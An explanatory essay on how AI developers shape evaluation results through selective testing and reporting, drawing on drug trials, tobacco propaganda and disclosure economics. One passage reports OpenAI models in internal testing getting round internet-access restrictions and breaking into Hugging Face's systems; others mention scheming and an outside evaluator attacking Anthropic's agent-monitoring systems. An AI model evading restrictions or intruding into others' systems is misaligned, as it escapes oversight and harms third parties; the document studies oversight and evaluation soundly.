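# Who controls what gets tested: selective testing by interested parties and the independent evaluation of AI systems

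## Who tests AI systems and who decides what is tested

Companies that build AI systems publish test results for them, such as programming scores or findings about whether a system could help someone break into a computer network. Often the company ran the tests itself and stands to gain or lose from the results. A company in that position can shape the results without falsifying anything. It can do so through selective testing, choosing which tests to run, on what and under which conditions, with the result in mind. It can also do so through selective reporting, publishing some results and withholding others. Both practices are older than AI, and researchers have studied them most closely in drug trials.

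In an invented example, a developer releases a language model called Heron with a model report, a document in which the developer describes the model and its test results (many companies call it a system card). Heron solved 84 of 100 programming problems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its leading rival solved 79. In another test, Heron succeeded at 12 of 100 network break-ins, below the 20 at which the developer has promised to add safeguards. A bank's technology officer reads the report, concludes that Heron is better than its rival at programming and is poor at hacking, and buys it.

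The figures are accurate, but both of the officer's conclusions are wrong. Heron had five attempts at each programming problem and could run its code before answering, while the rival's 79 came from a single attempt without tools. Under the rival's conditions, Heron solves 74. The developer also ran three other programming benchmarks, found the rival ahead on all of them, and left them out. In the break-in test, the conditions lowered Heron's score. It had one attempt and no tools, and the version tested refuses most requests about hacking. A version without those refusals scores 35 when given five attempts and a set of tools.

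Selection differs from fabrication and honest error because it leaves each figure accurate while favoring whoever does the choosing. If the developer had fabricated a result by printing 84 for a run that scored 74, anyone with the logs could prove the number false. Checking the logs might also reveal an honest error, such as a bug in the scoring script that counts unfinished programs as correct. Scoring bugs can raise or lower a result. Someone who checked the Heron report's published numbers against the logs would find nothing wrong.

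A developer can test selectively without anyone there intending to deceive. Engineers who see a disappointing programming score suspect a fault in the set-up, so they look for it and run the test again. A low break-in score doesn't raise the same suspicion, so they move on, especially when a release date is close. Each step is defensible on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. It also points to groupthink, the habit in close teams of keeping doubts quiet.

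Heron's developer wants high scores on programming tests because programming skill sells the product. It wants low scores on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help cause serious harm, because a high score may mean delay or expensive safeguards. But the same work raises both scores, since a model's result depends on its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules through which testers run it, and on elicitation, the effort they make to draw out its best performance. A developer that elicits hard for programming and lightly for hacking can get the high score it wants on the first and the low score it wants on the second.

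Developers' interest in low danger scores is limited, because they have their own reasons to fear a real disaster, and those that sell security tools may welcome a high hacking score. Still, a reader who knows nothing about how a model's abilities were elicited should worry that its programming score is too high and its hacking score too low.

### Who runs the tests

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models during and after training and write the model reports. Outside the companies, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies what models can do when they act on their own and how well developers control them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model secretly working against its developers towards goals they never intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government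 body, tests models before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the American body a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reports that officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Academics and specialist benchmark makers write many of the tests that others use. The outside work on GPT-5 included a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

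Self-evaluation is a company's testing of its own system. Its great advantage is that staff can see training data, unreleased versions and internal logs. After reviewing public comments, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluation was more mature than external evaluation, but warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. Third-party evaluation is testing by any body outside the developer, and it differs considerably depending on whether the developer requested it.

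In an invited evaluation, the developer asks outsiders to help assess its model. OpenAI describes three forms: outside teams run their own tests, outside teams review the company's methods, or subject experts try the model on realistic tasks and fill in structured surveys about it. OpenAI used the second form for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its procedure and results, and changed the procedure in response.

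Companies can also invite outsiders to work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents, an arrangement called an embedded assessment. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to the practice. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

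Evaluators working without a developer's invitation can test only what the public can access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports going back to March 2023. Twelve are labeled "Partnership". The other three, labeled "No company involvement", all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download. METR takes no payment for evaluations, though several developers give it access and free usage. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators across the field had the same access as ordinary customers.

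An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. It may include tests, but an auditor can also read internal records, interview staff and check whether the company kept its promises. The weak point in AI audits is the standard. NTIA noted in 2024 that there were no consensus standards for AI, so auditors had to weigh many factors case by case. Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing in the full sense they define had not begun by December 2025, but they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

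### The chain of decisions behind a result

Seven decisions lie behind any published result:

1. which question to ask
2. which version of the product to test
3. what comparator to use (the rival product, dose or baseline on the other side of the comparison) and under what conditions
4. who runs the test
5. which results to publish
6. how to describe them
7. who must act on them

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, make most of the decisions about who tests those models and what is tested. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, attribute this to developers' control of the data, logs and model access that a serious test needs, which lets them largely dictate its terms.

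Developers choose most of what is tested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI named four areas for outside review in September 2026. These include the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments defending its handling of a risk, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Outsiders have more freedom within an area than in choosing the areas, since OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. The US government has chosen one subject itself, the hacking ability of advanced models, which is tested under a voluntary framework described by Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the White House had not published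 the framework, so outsiders could not examine what the tests involve.

Which version of a model is tested matters as much as what it is tested for. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that it plans to release. It allows deeper access where it thinks the evaluation needs it, such as access to a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request however harmful. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside testers often tested the final version shortly before release. Such tests miss anything a model does earlier, inside the company. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the problem arose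 much earlier in development.

Whoever runs a test usually chooses its conditions and which systems to compare. A benchmark's maker sets the tasks and the scoring rule, but a developer that uses the benchmark generally chooses the test harness, the number of attempts and which competitors' scores to publish alongside its own. An outside evaluator can set its own conditions within the limits of its access to the system.

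Developers also decide whether anyone else tests their systems. In the safety policies quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible", which leaves each company to judge when that is. A developer can also control which individuals do the testing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on every request for further access.

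Control over publication is more divided. Developers alone decide which of their own results to release, uninvited evaluators can publish what they like, and invited evaluators have partial control. In 2025 OpenAI reviewed and approved invited evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the newer agreement, Transluce controls its own text, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

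Most readers see the developer's description of an outside evaluation, in the model report. Brundage and colleagues found that some of these reports mention outside evaluators only in general terms or leave them unnamed, so readers cannot ask the evaluator what it did. They add that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

Fewer outsiders control the last decision, who must act on the findings, than any of the others. A developer that finds a dangerous capability usually decides how to respond under its own policy. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is at least somewhat removed from the staff who built the model. Londono (2026) notes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the joint commitment between the White House and leading developers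 is voluntary, but Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

### Why drug trials are the main comparison

Much of what researchers know about the size of these effects comes from medicine, where testers are in a very similar position. A drug company often sponsors its own trials, meaning that it pays for them and gains or loses by the results, and it has a say in the dose, the rival treatment and the measure of success. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter describe drug regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a possible state veto. Regulators see trial results that journals never publish, so researchers have been able to compare the two and measure what was left out. The comparison between drugs and AI is weaker in other respects. The tablet on sale contains the molecule from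 the trial, whereas developers change their models often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Doctors and regulators broadly agree on which outcomes count, such as deaths or relapses, but there is no agreed set of tests for models, and no American regulator has a comparable veto over their release. A drug trial can also take years, while a developer can rerun many benchmarks in an afternoon and so has far more results to pick from. Drug trials are therefore good evidence of how selection works, even among professionals under supervision, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages in AI.

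## Why true test results can still mislead

How much a published result misleads depends largely on how many other results the company could have published instead. In simple cases, basic arithmetic is enough to calculate the effect. How the result affects readers then depends on whether they allow for the unpublished results, and economists and philosophers have modeled both cases.

### One success out of many tests

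Suppose a company tests a product that does nothing. Any test has some chance of coming out favorably by luck, which statisticians call its false-positive rate, written here as a. Researchers often accept a rate of 5%. A single test of the useless product then fails, as it should, with probability 1 − a. If the tests are independent, so that luck in one has no bearing on luck in another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

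1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a worthless product has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and the tests are independent, a company that runs twenty tests has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one pass that it can truthfully report.

The strength of that success as evidence depends on how much more often an effective product would produce one than a useless product would. Suppose an effective product passes each test 80% of the time and a useless one passes 5% of the time. If the company ran a single test, the success favors effectiveness by 16 to 1. If it ran twenty and hid the failures, an effective product would almost certainly have produced at least one success, but a useless one would have done so 64% of the time, so the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1.

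| Tests run | Useless product has a success to show | Effective product has a success to show | One displayed success favors effectiveness by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 16 to 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 96% | 9.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 23% | over 99.9% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 40% | over 99.9% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 to 1 |

The reader sees one success in every row. Someone who saw all twenty results, including the nineteen failures that contain nearly all the information, would conclude that the product is useless, at odds of about 450 billion to one.

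The share of passing products that work depends on both these odds and how common good products are. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 5% and 80% in an example with twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one. If each drug gets one trial, one ineffective drug passes on average for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of the drugs that pass do not work, even though nobody has hidden any results. If every company could run twenty trials of its drug and hide the failures, the figure would be 93%.

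The US Food and Drug Administration usually expects two successful trials of a drug. A placebo has about a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, so it passes both about once in 1,600 attempts. If the agency accepted a success in either trial, the formula would put the placebo's chance at 1 − 0.975², or 4.94%, which is 79 times as high. Bates and colleagues consider that standard looser than the agency's normal practice, but they point out that the agency approved aducanumab after only one of two trials had a statistically significant result.

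AI models are seldom useless, and the usual claim for a new one is that it beats a rival. If two models are equally good, which of them comes out ahead on a given benchmark is roughly a coin flip. Ten flips can fall in 1,024 ways, of which 56 give the new model fewer than three wins. It therefore wins at least three of the ten comparisons 94.5% of the time, and its developer can publish a chart with three wins on it. Even a weaker model, with only a 30% chance of winning each comparison, has three wins to show 62% of the time. The developer of Heron, the invented model in the previous section, ran four programming benchmarks and published one. A model exactly equal to its rival would have had at least one win to publish in 15 cases out of 16. (Picking the best of many scores also inflates the score itself, a separate effect that a later section measures.)

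In dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, the developer would prefer a test to find nothing. If a model has a dangerous ability and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five independent tests will miss it.

These formulas assume that tests are independent, but AI benchmarks for the same skill overlap, so a model that fails one will often fail the next. Twenty overlapping benchmarks therefore give a useless model fewer chances to pass by luck than twenty independent ones. However, it is also easy to undercount n. A developer that tries five versions of a model in four harnesses on three benchmarks has sixty results to choose from, though a reader might count only three.

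### What readers can infer from silence

In theory, readers can protect themselves by treating every missing result as a bad one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller, who knows the number, may be vague about it but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty. Sellers therefore do best to state the exact number, however small.

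Economists call this unraveling, and it works the same way with test scores. Suppose everyone knows that every developer has run a certain test, on which any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If readers assume that a developer who doesn't publish scored the average of 50, every developer who scored above 50 will publish. The rest now average 25, so those who scored above 25 publish too, and this continues until everyone who scored above zero has published.

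Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing what it does, the salesman withholds nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom then supposes that the buyer can take in only k of the N pieces. In one equilibrium of this version, the salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one shown. The buyer knows N and so allows for the selection, much as a reader who knew that a company had run twenty tests would use the last row of the table.

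Both arguments assume that sellers cannot lie, that buyers can check statements at no cost, and that buyers know what the seller has. The last assumption is the weakest. Milgrom concedes that buyers in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making N uncertain, but leaves that to others.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes Dye's 1985 model, in which the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. Unraveling then fails, because nobody can prove that they have nothing to show.

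An invented case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take the test with scores from 0 to 100 again, suppose that the score measures quality exactly, and let readers think it equally likely that the developer ran the test or never did. Call the quality they credit to a silent developer s. Developers with scores above s publish. The silent ones are a mixture of those that never ran the test, whose quality averages 50, and those with scores below s, which average s/2. For readers to be right on average, s has to equal the average of the mixture:

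s = (½ × 50 + ½ × s/100 × s/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × s/100)

The solution is s ≈ 41. Readers therefore assume a score of 41 for a developer that scored 10 and kept quiet. They assume the same for a developer that never ran the test, although 50 would be fair. If readers are 90% sure that the test took place, s falls to 24, and it approaches zero only as they become certain.

The doubt is harder to remove when there are many tests. Jiang gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors, who do not know when the private period began. The manager can leave the early months out of the published record. However long that record is, investors always have reason to suspect that it could have been longer. Jiang sees the same problem wherever a firm could disclose many different measures, as an AI developer with several hundred benchmarks can.

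Unraveling can also be incomplete for more ordinary reasons. According to the summary of earlier work in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), sellers with poor results will not disclose them if disclosure has a cost. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) considers readers who choose among only a few options, such as two or three products. A slightly better result may not change such a reader's choice, so the sender has less reason to reveal it.

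In AI, a missing test result is most informative when the test is standard. If every rival publishes a score on a programming benchmark and one developer leaves it out, customers can reasonably suspect a poor score, because they know the developer could have run the test in an afternoon. They can infer much less when the missing result is from a test they have never heard of, or from a known test run in an unusual harness. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep the details of some dangerous-capability tests private, and a developer with an embarrassing result can use those reasons as an excuse to withhold it.

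### How hidden tests can hurt the company that runs them

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that being able to hide tests often does not benefit a company when readers are alert. In the paper's model, a company publicly announces one test and must publish the outcome. It may then run further tests in private and publish whichever results it likes. Readers do not know how many further tests it can run.

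In their leading example, a product is either good or bad, and at the start neither the company nor the reader knows which. The reader has three options, such as no contract, a small contract and a large one, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the company. The reader chooses the first if the probability that the product is good is below one third, the second if it is between one third and two thirds, and the third if it is above two thirds. Suppose the probability starts at one quarter.

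Without a test, the company gets 0. With a perfect test, it gets 3 when the product is good, which is a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.75 on average. Dai and colleagues call this average the full-disclosure payoff.

The company can do better with a lenient test that passes every good product and two thirds of the bad ones. If 6 of 24 products are good and 18 are bad, all 6 good ones pass, along with 12 bad ones. A product that passes is therefore good with probability 6/18, or one third, which is just enough for the small contract (assuming the reader breaks the tie in the company's favor). Three quarters of products pass and each earns 2, for an average of 1.5. No other test earns more. That average is the commitment payoff, which the company could count on if it could commit to running no other tests.

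Suppose the company then runs a perfect test in private after the lenient one. If the product is good, the company publishes the proof and moves from 2 to 3, and if it is bad, the company says nothing and keeps the 2. If readers suspected nothing, this would raise the company's average from 1.5 to 1.75.

The plan fails if readers know that half of companies can run the extra test. Of the 18 products that pass the lenient test, 3 of the good ones now come with proof. The other 15 have only the lenient pass, and 3 of those are good. That is one in five, below the one third needed, so the reader offers nothing. The lenient test is then worthless even to companies that had no extra test to hide. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in this situation gives the company its 1.5.

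A stricter public test would remove the temptation. If it passed every good product but only one in six of the bad ones, 6 good and 3 bad products out of 24 would pass, so a product that passed would have a two-thirds probability of being good. The reader would offer the large contract, and no private result could get the company a better offer. If readers took the pass at face value, the company would average 1.125, still well below 1.5.

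The company can fall short of its full payoff of 1.5 when readers are unsure how many hidden tests it can run. If they know it can run exactly seven more tests, it can run seven meaningless ones and publish them all, which proves that nothing is missing and earns it the full 1.5. If readers are nearly sure of the number, there is an equilibrium where the company gets close to 1.5. When many different numbers seem plausible, it gets less than 1.5 in every equilibrium of this example. If readers can set no upper limit on the number, there is an equilibrium where the company reveals the truth in its public test and earns only 0.75. These results still hold if each test has a small cost. Uncertainty doesn't always hurt the company, though. In another example, where the reader has four options and there is at most one hidden test, the company can still reach its commitment payoff.

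The reader doesn't necessarily lose when the company does. In the 0.75 outcome, the reader learns exactly which products are good. But a company with a decent product has a reason to want a way to prove that it ran no other tests. Registration, which means recording a test publicly before running it, partly provides one.

The case without an upper limit is the closest to AI testing, since people outside a developer cannot count its private runs. The assumptions about readers are less realistic. Readers are assumed to understand the design of each published test, have a sensible estimate of how many others there might be, and work out what it means when a result is not published. The bank officer who took Heron's 84 at face value did none of this, and a developer whose customers mostly read that way will benefit from hiding results.

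### When a useless product is worth testing

So far the company already had a product and only had to decide what to show. The standard of proof also affects which products it puts forward. Bates and colleagues model a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. The company pays a cost C for a trial and earns a profit R if the regulator approves the drug. A company with a useless drug wins approval at the false-positive rate a, so on average it gains aR − C. The trial is worth running whenever

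aR > C

In their example, a trial of a useless drug costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of a false positive. If approval brings $100 million, the trial loses $5 million on average, so the company doesn't run it. If approval brings $1 billion, the same trial gains $40 million on average, so regulators will now receive useless drugs even though the false-positive rate hasn't changed. Cutting that rate to 0.5% would make the trial lose money on average again.

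The result implies that regulators should keep the false-positive rate, a, below C/R, the cost of the trial divided by the profit from success. A companion paper, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), adds that as long as companies do not lose money on their trials overall, the share of approvals that go to useless products is at most aR/C. A regulator willing to tolerate one useless product in four would set the rate at a quarter of C/R. Weak candidates are plentiful. The paper cites an estimate of 30,000 abandoned compounds for every drug that reaches the final stage of trials.

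Cheap tests make the rule very hard to satisfy. Suppose a benchmark run costs a developer $10,000 and a good headline result brings in $10 million of sales. The false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% to discourage a baseless claim. At 5%, each attempt earns the developer an average of $490,000 after the cost of the run. If the developer can hide its failures, it faces the same calculation after each one, so it has a financial incentive to keep trying until it succeeds. That takes an average of twenty attempts and costs $200,000. In drug trials, cost helps deter baseless claims because few companies can afford to run a large trial twenty times.

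Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also point out that a strict standard discourages the hunt for lucky results only insofar as data are costly to collect. In their model, the company chooses the size of its trial as well. Makers of products worse than those already on sale choose the smallest trial the rules allow, which is cheap and leaves the most room for luck. Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, study researchers who search existing data at no cost. With enough variables and computing power, such a researcher can find a chance pattern that meets any standard. They propose publishing a deliberately noisy copy of the data and checking each finding against the original, where many patterns that exist only in the noise will fail. Benchmark makers who keep some tasks secret rely on a similar idea.

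Bates and colleagues assume a regulator with a fixed pass mark, but AI benchmarks have neither. A higher score instead brings somewhat more sales, and nobody has established the false-positive rate of a typical benchmark comparison. Developers also seldom know in advance that an AI model is no better than its rival. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical model leaves out ways that reputation and lawsuits restrain drug companies. Reputation also matters to AI developers whose customers can try their models.

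The comparison with drug trials fits dangerous-capability tests even less well, because the developer's own policy may require the test and the developer profits if it misses a danger. A small test with few attempts and little elicitation costs less and is also more likely to produce the low score the developer wants. Cost therefore pushes the developer towards a weaker test, whereas in drug trials it discourages companies from entering weak products.

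### Passing on only the favorable studies

A company can benefit from selecting results without running any tests itself. In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to counter the evidence that smoking causes cancer with science of their own. The committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet highlighting research that favored the industry, much of it by independent scientists. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this selective sharing and distinguish it from biased production, in which the industry pays for studies itself and publishes only the favorable ones.

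In simulations of both strategies, scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments. Action A is familiar and works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either a bit better or a bit worse than A. In each round, every scientist who leans towards B tries it n times and shares the results with colleagues. All the scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Policy makers start out doubtful about B, run no tests and listen to some of the scientists.

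The policy makers also hear from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those in which B worked less than half the time. All of these results are real, but for many settings of the simulation the scientists become more than 99% confident in B while the policy makers become almost certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs follow the scientists' with a slight lag.

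The propagandist needs studies that point the wrong way by chance. A study with n trials does so when B succeeds fewer than n/2 times, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. If B works 55% of the time, a study with one trial points the wrong way 45% of the time. The probability falls to 26% with 10 trials, about 13% with 100, and less than one in a thousand with 1,000. Twenty scientists who each run 10 trials would give the propagandist about five misleading studies per round.

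The same figures show why a propagandist who pays for research should split it into the smallest studies possible. Weatherall and colleagues point out that a propagandist with enough money for 1,000 trials could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 450 of those studies would be failures. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly produce evidence for B, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish.

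In the simulation, extra scientists do not reliably help the policy makers under selective sharing, because each policy maker still listens to the same number of scientists while the propagandist has more studies to collect that point the wrong way by chance. Extra scientists do help under biased production. Selective sharing is often the more effective strategy, particularly when the scientific community is large and its studies are small, and it costs much less. A journalist with no bad intentions can also slow the policy makers down by reporting one study for each side in every round for the sake of balance. The policy makers still move towards the right answer, but much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random.

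These policy makers are far more trusting than the readers in Dai and colleagues' model. They treat each result as if nobody had selected it, and in the main version they count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakens the propagandist without changing the overall pattern. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might learn to discount filtered evidence, but they do not model this, and they warn that some rules for discounting that look reasonable lead to lasting polarization. Real readers of AI test results probably fall between the two groups, since specialists know that developers choose what to publish but many customers see little more than a chart.

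AI developers have plenty of small studies to draw on. A developer can report a benchmark of 1,000 tasks as twenty categories of 50 tasks each, and a model that is slightly worse overall will probably lead in several of them. A developer can also quote outside evaluations in which its model did well, which is selective sharing in the strict sense. But the simulation assumes a fixed fact that scientists uncover over many rounds, whereas a new model may replace the old one before outsiders have finished testing it. Unlike the public in the tobacco case, anyone with a modest budget can rerun a public benchmark in full, including the unfavorable categories, once a model is on sale, but they cannot rerun tests of versions that the developer never released.

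## Choosing what to test and what to compare it with

A company that designs its tests in its own favor will get fewer bad results and won't need to withhold any. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, lists the choices that drug companies can use to do this, including the rival treatment, the doses, the patients, the length of the trial and the measure of success. According to Sismondo, Merck made most of these choices in its own favor in one or another of its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. AI developers make similar choices when they pick a benchmark, a rival model and the conditions of a test.

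### How drug companies can design trials they are likely to win

Almost any active drug looks good beside a placebo. Doctors choosing between two drugs learn more from a head-to-head trial, in which some patients get one drug and some get the other. But the company that pays for the trial usually chooses the dose of its rival's drug. Too low a dose makes the rival drug look ineffective, and too high a dose causes side effects.

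Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found signs that trials of newer schizophrenia drugs gave competing drugs at doses that were too high or too low. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Risperidone's maker tested it at 2 to 6 milligrams, while competitors consistently used more, and some trials allowed 12. Trials that compared olanzapine with a competitor's drug often capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although its most effective dose was 20.

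The length of a trial can matter for the same reason. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps, whereas patients can start on a full dose of olanzapine, so a short trial may end before risperidone has taken full effect. The choice of patients can also handicap an older drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials compared several newer drugs with it, and some patients had probably already tried it without success. Trial organizers seldom reported whether they had excluded these patients.

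The company also decides what counts as success. If its drug is known to cause little weight gain, it can run a trial comparing weight gain with that of a drug known to cause a lot. Or it can run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a drug is not much worse than its rival, and choose how much worse is acceptable. Heres and colleagues criticize two trials that accepted just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowers patients' symptom scores by 20 points, a company using that threshold could call its drug equivalent even though the data were consistent with a reduction of little more than 12.

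Heres and colleagues collected 42 reports of head-to-head drug trials to see how often the sponsor's drug came out ahead. Drug companies had helped pay for 33 of the trials, and 30 of those had usable abstracts. The researchers replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial then rated which drug its abstract favored. Both picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts, or 90%. If each abstract were equally likely to favor either drug, the sponsor's drug would be favored in 27 or more of the 30 about once in 237,000 times.

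Trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone reached opposite conclusions depending on which drug's maker had paid. Companies' choosing to fund trials they had good reason to expect to win cannot explain the whole pattern, because olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 trials and found a consistent ranking, with olanzapine first, risperidone second and quetiapine third.

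The 90% does not isolate the effect of design, because companies may have left unfavorable trials unpublished and the doctors rated abstracts, whose wording can also favor the sponsor. Heres and colleagues call their list of design faults speculative, since only repeating each trial without the fault could prove that the fault changed the result. They considered most of the faults subtle and did not think the sponsors meant to mislead anyone.

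A larger body of evidence points the same way, though less clearly. Sismondo describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, which combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Yet they did no worse on the usual quality checks and were better at concealing who was getting which treatment, so a reviewer using a standard checklist would have missed whatever caused the difference. Sismondo concludes that industry funding biases results. Judging by these averages alone, companies might have had more promising drugs to test, but the contradictory antipsychotic trials make that a poor explanation for the whole difference.

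### Which questions get asked

A sponsor can avoid an unwelcome answer more completely by paying for research on a different question. For decades, the committee that the American tobacco companies set up and its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, put much of their money into grants for research on other possible causes of disease, such as heredity, viruses and stress. A study of heredity and lung cancer can be honest, correct and useful. But even many such studies don't show how dangerous cigarettes are, and they give the industry more research to cite when someone asks what else might cause the disease. Checking the studies one by one would not reveal this problem, because it comes from what the industry chose not to fund.

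AI developers also barely address some questions about their models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it did not cover and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to interpret the result.

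Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap arises because the researchers searched for outside papers by subject, so those papers nearly always covered the subject in question, while developers' reports scored zero for everything they left out. The differences among subjects are more revealing than the overall gap. Developers covered sensitive content most consistently, and one interviewee explained that companies worry about toxic output damaging their reputation. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labelers and moderators, and outside evaluations hardly covered them either.

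Reuel and colleagues attribute some of these gaps, those on privacy and working conditions, to the lack of a good method. That explanation does not fit environmental costs, which developers used to report. The average score on that subject fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the earlier figure covers only four models. An interviewee from one company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Outsiders cannot fill this gap on their own because they need to know how much computing power a developer used and where its data centers are. They do much better on bias, which they can test by prompting the finished model.

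### Benchmarks and harnesses

A developer that wants to measure reasoning or programming has many benchmarks to choose from, and they do not all measure the same thing. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to measure or no definition. Two reasoning benchmarks can therefore rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake.

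How a benchmark's makers select questions can also favor some models over others. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks. On a test built only from tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A will score 100% and B will score zero. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, has a milder bias of this kind. Its makers wanted hard questions, so they kept only those that five chosen models had all failed. A new model with the same ability as those five but different weaknesses will beat them on that test. Wohnig and colleagues point out that such a bias can be unintentional, but a developer that knows about it can still choose which benchmarks to include in its announcement.

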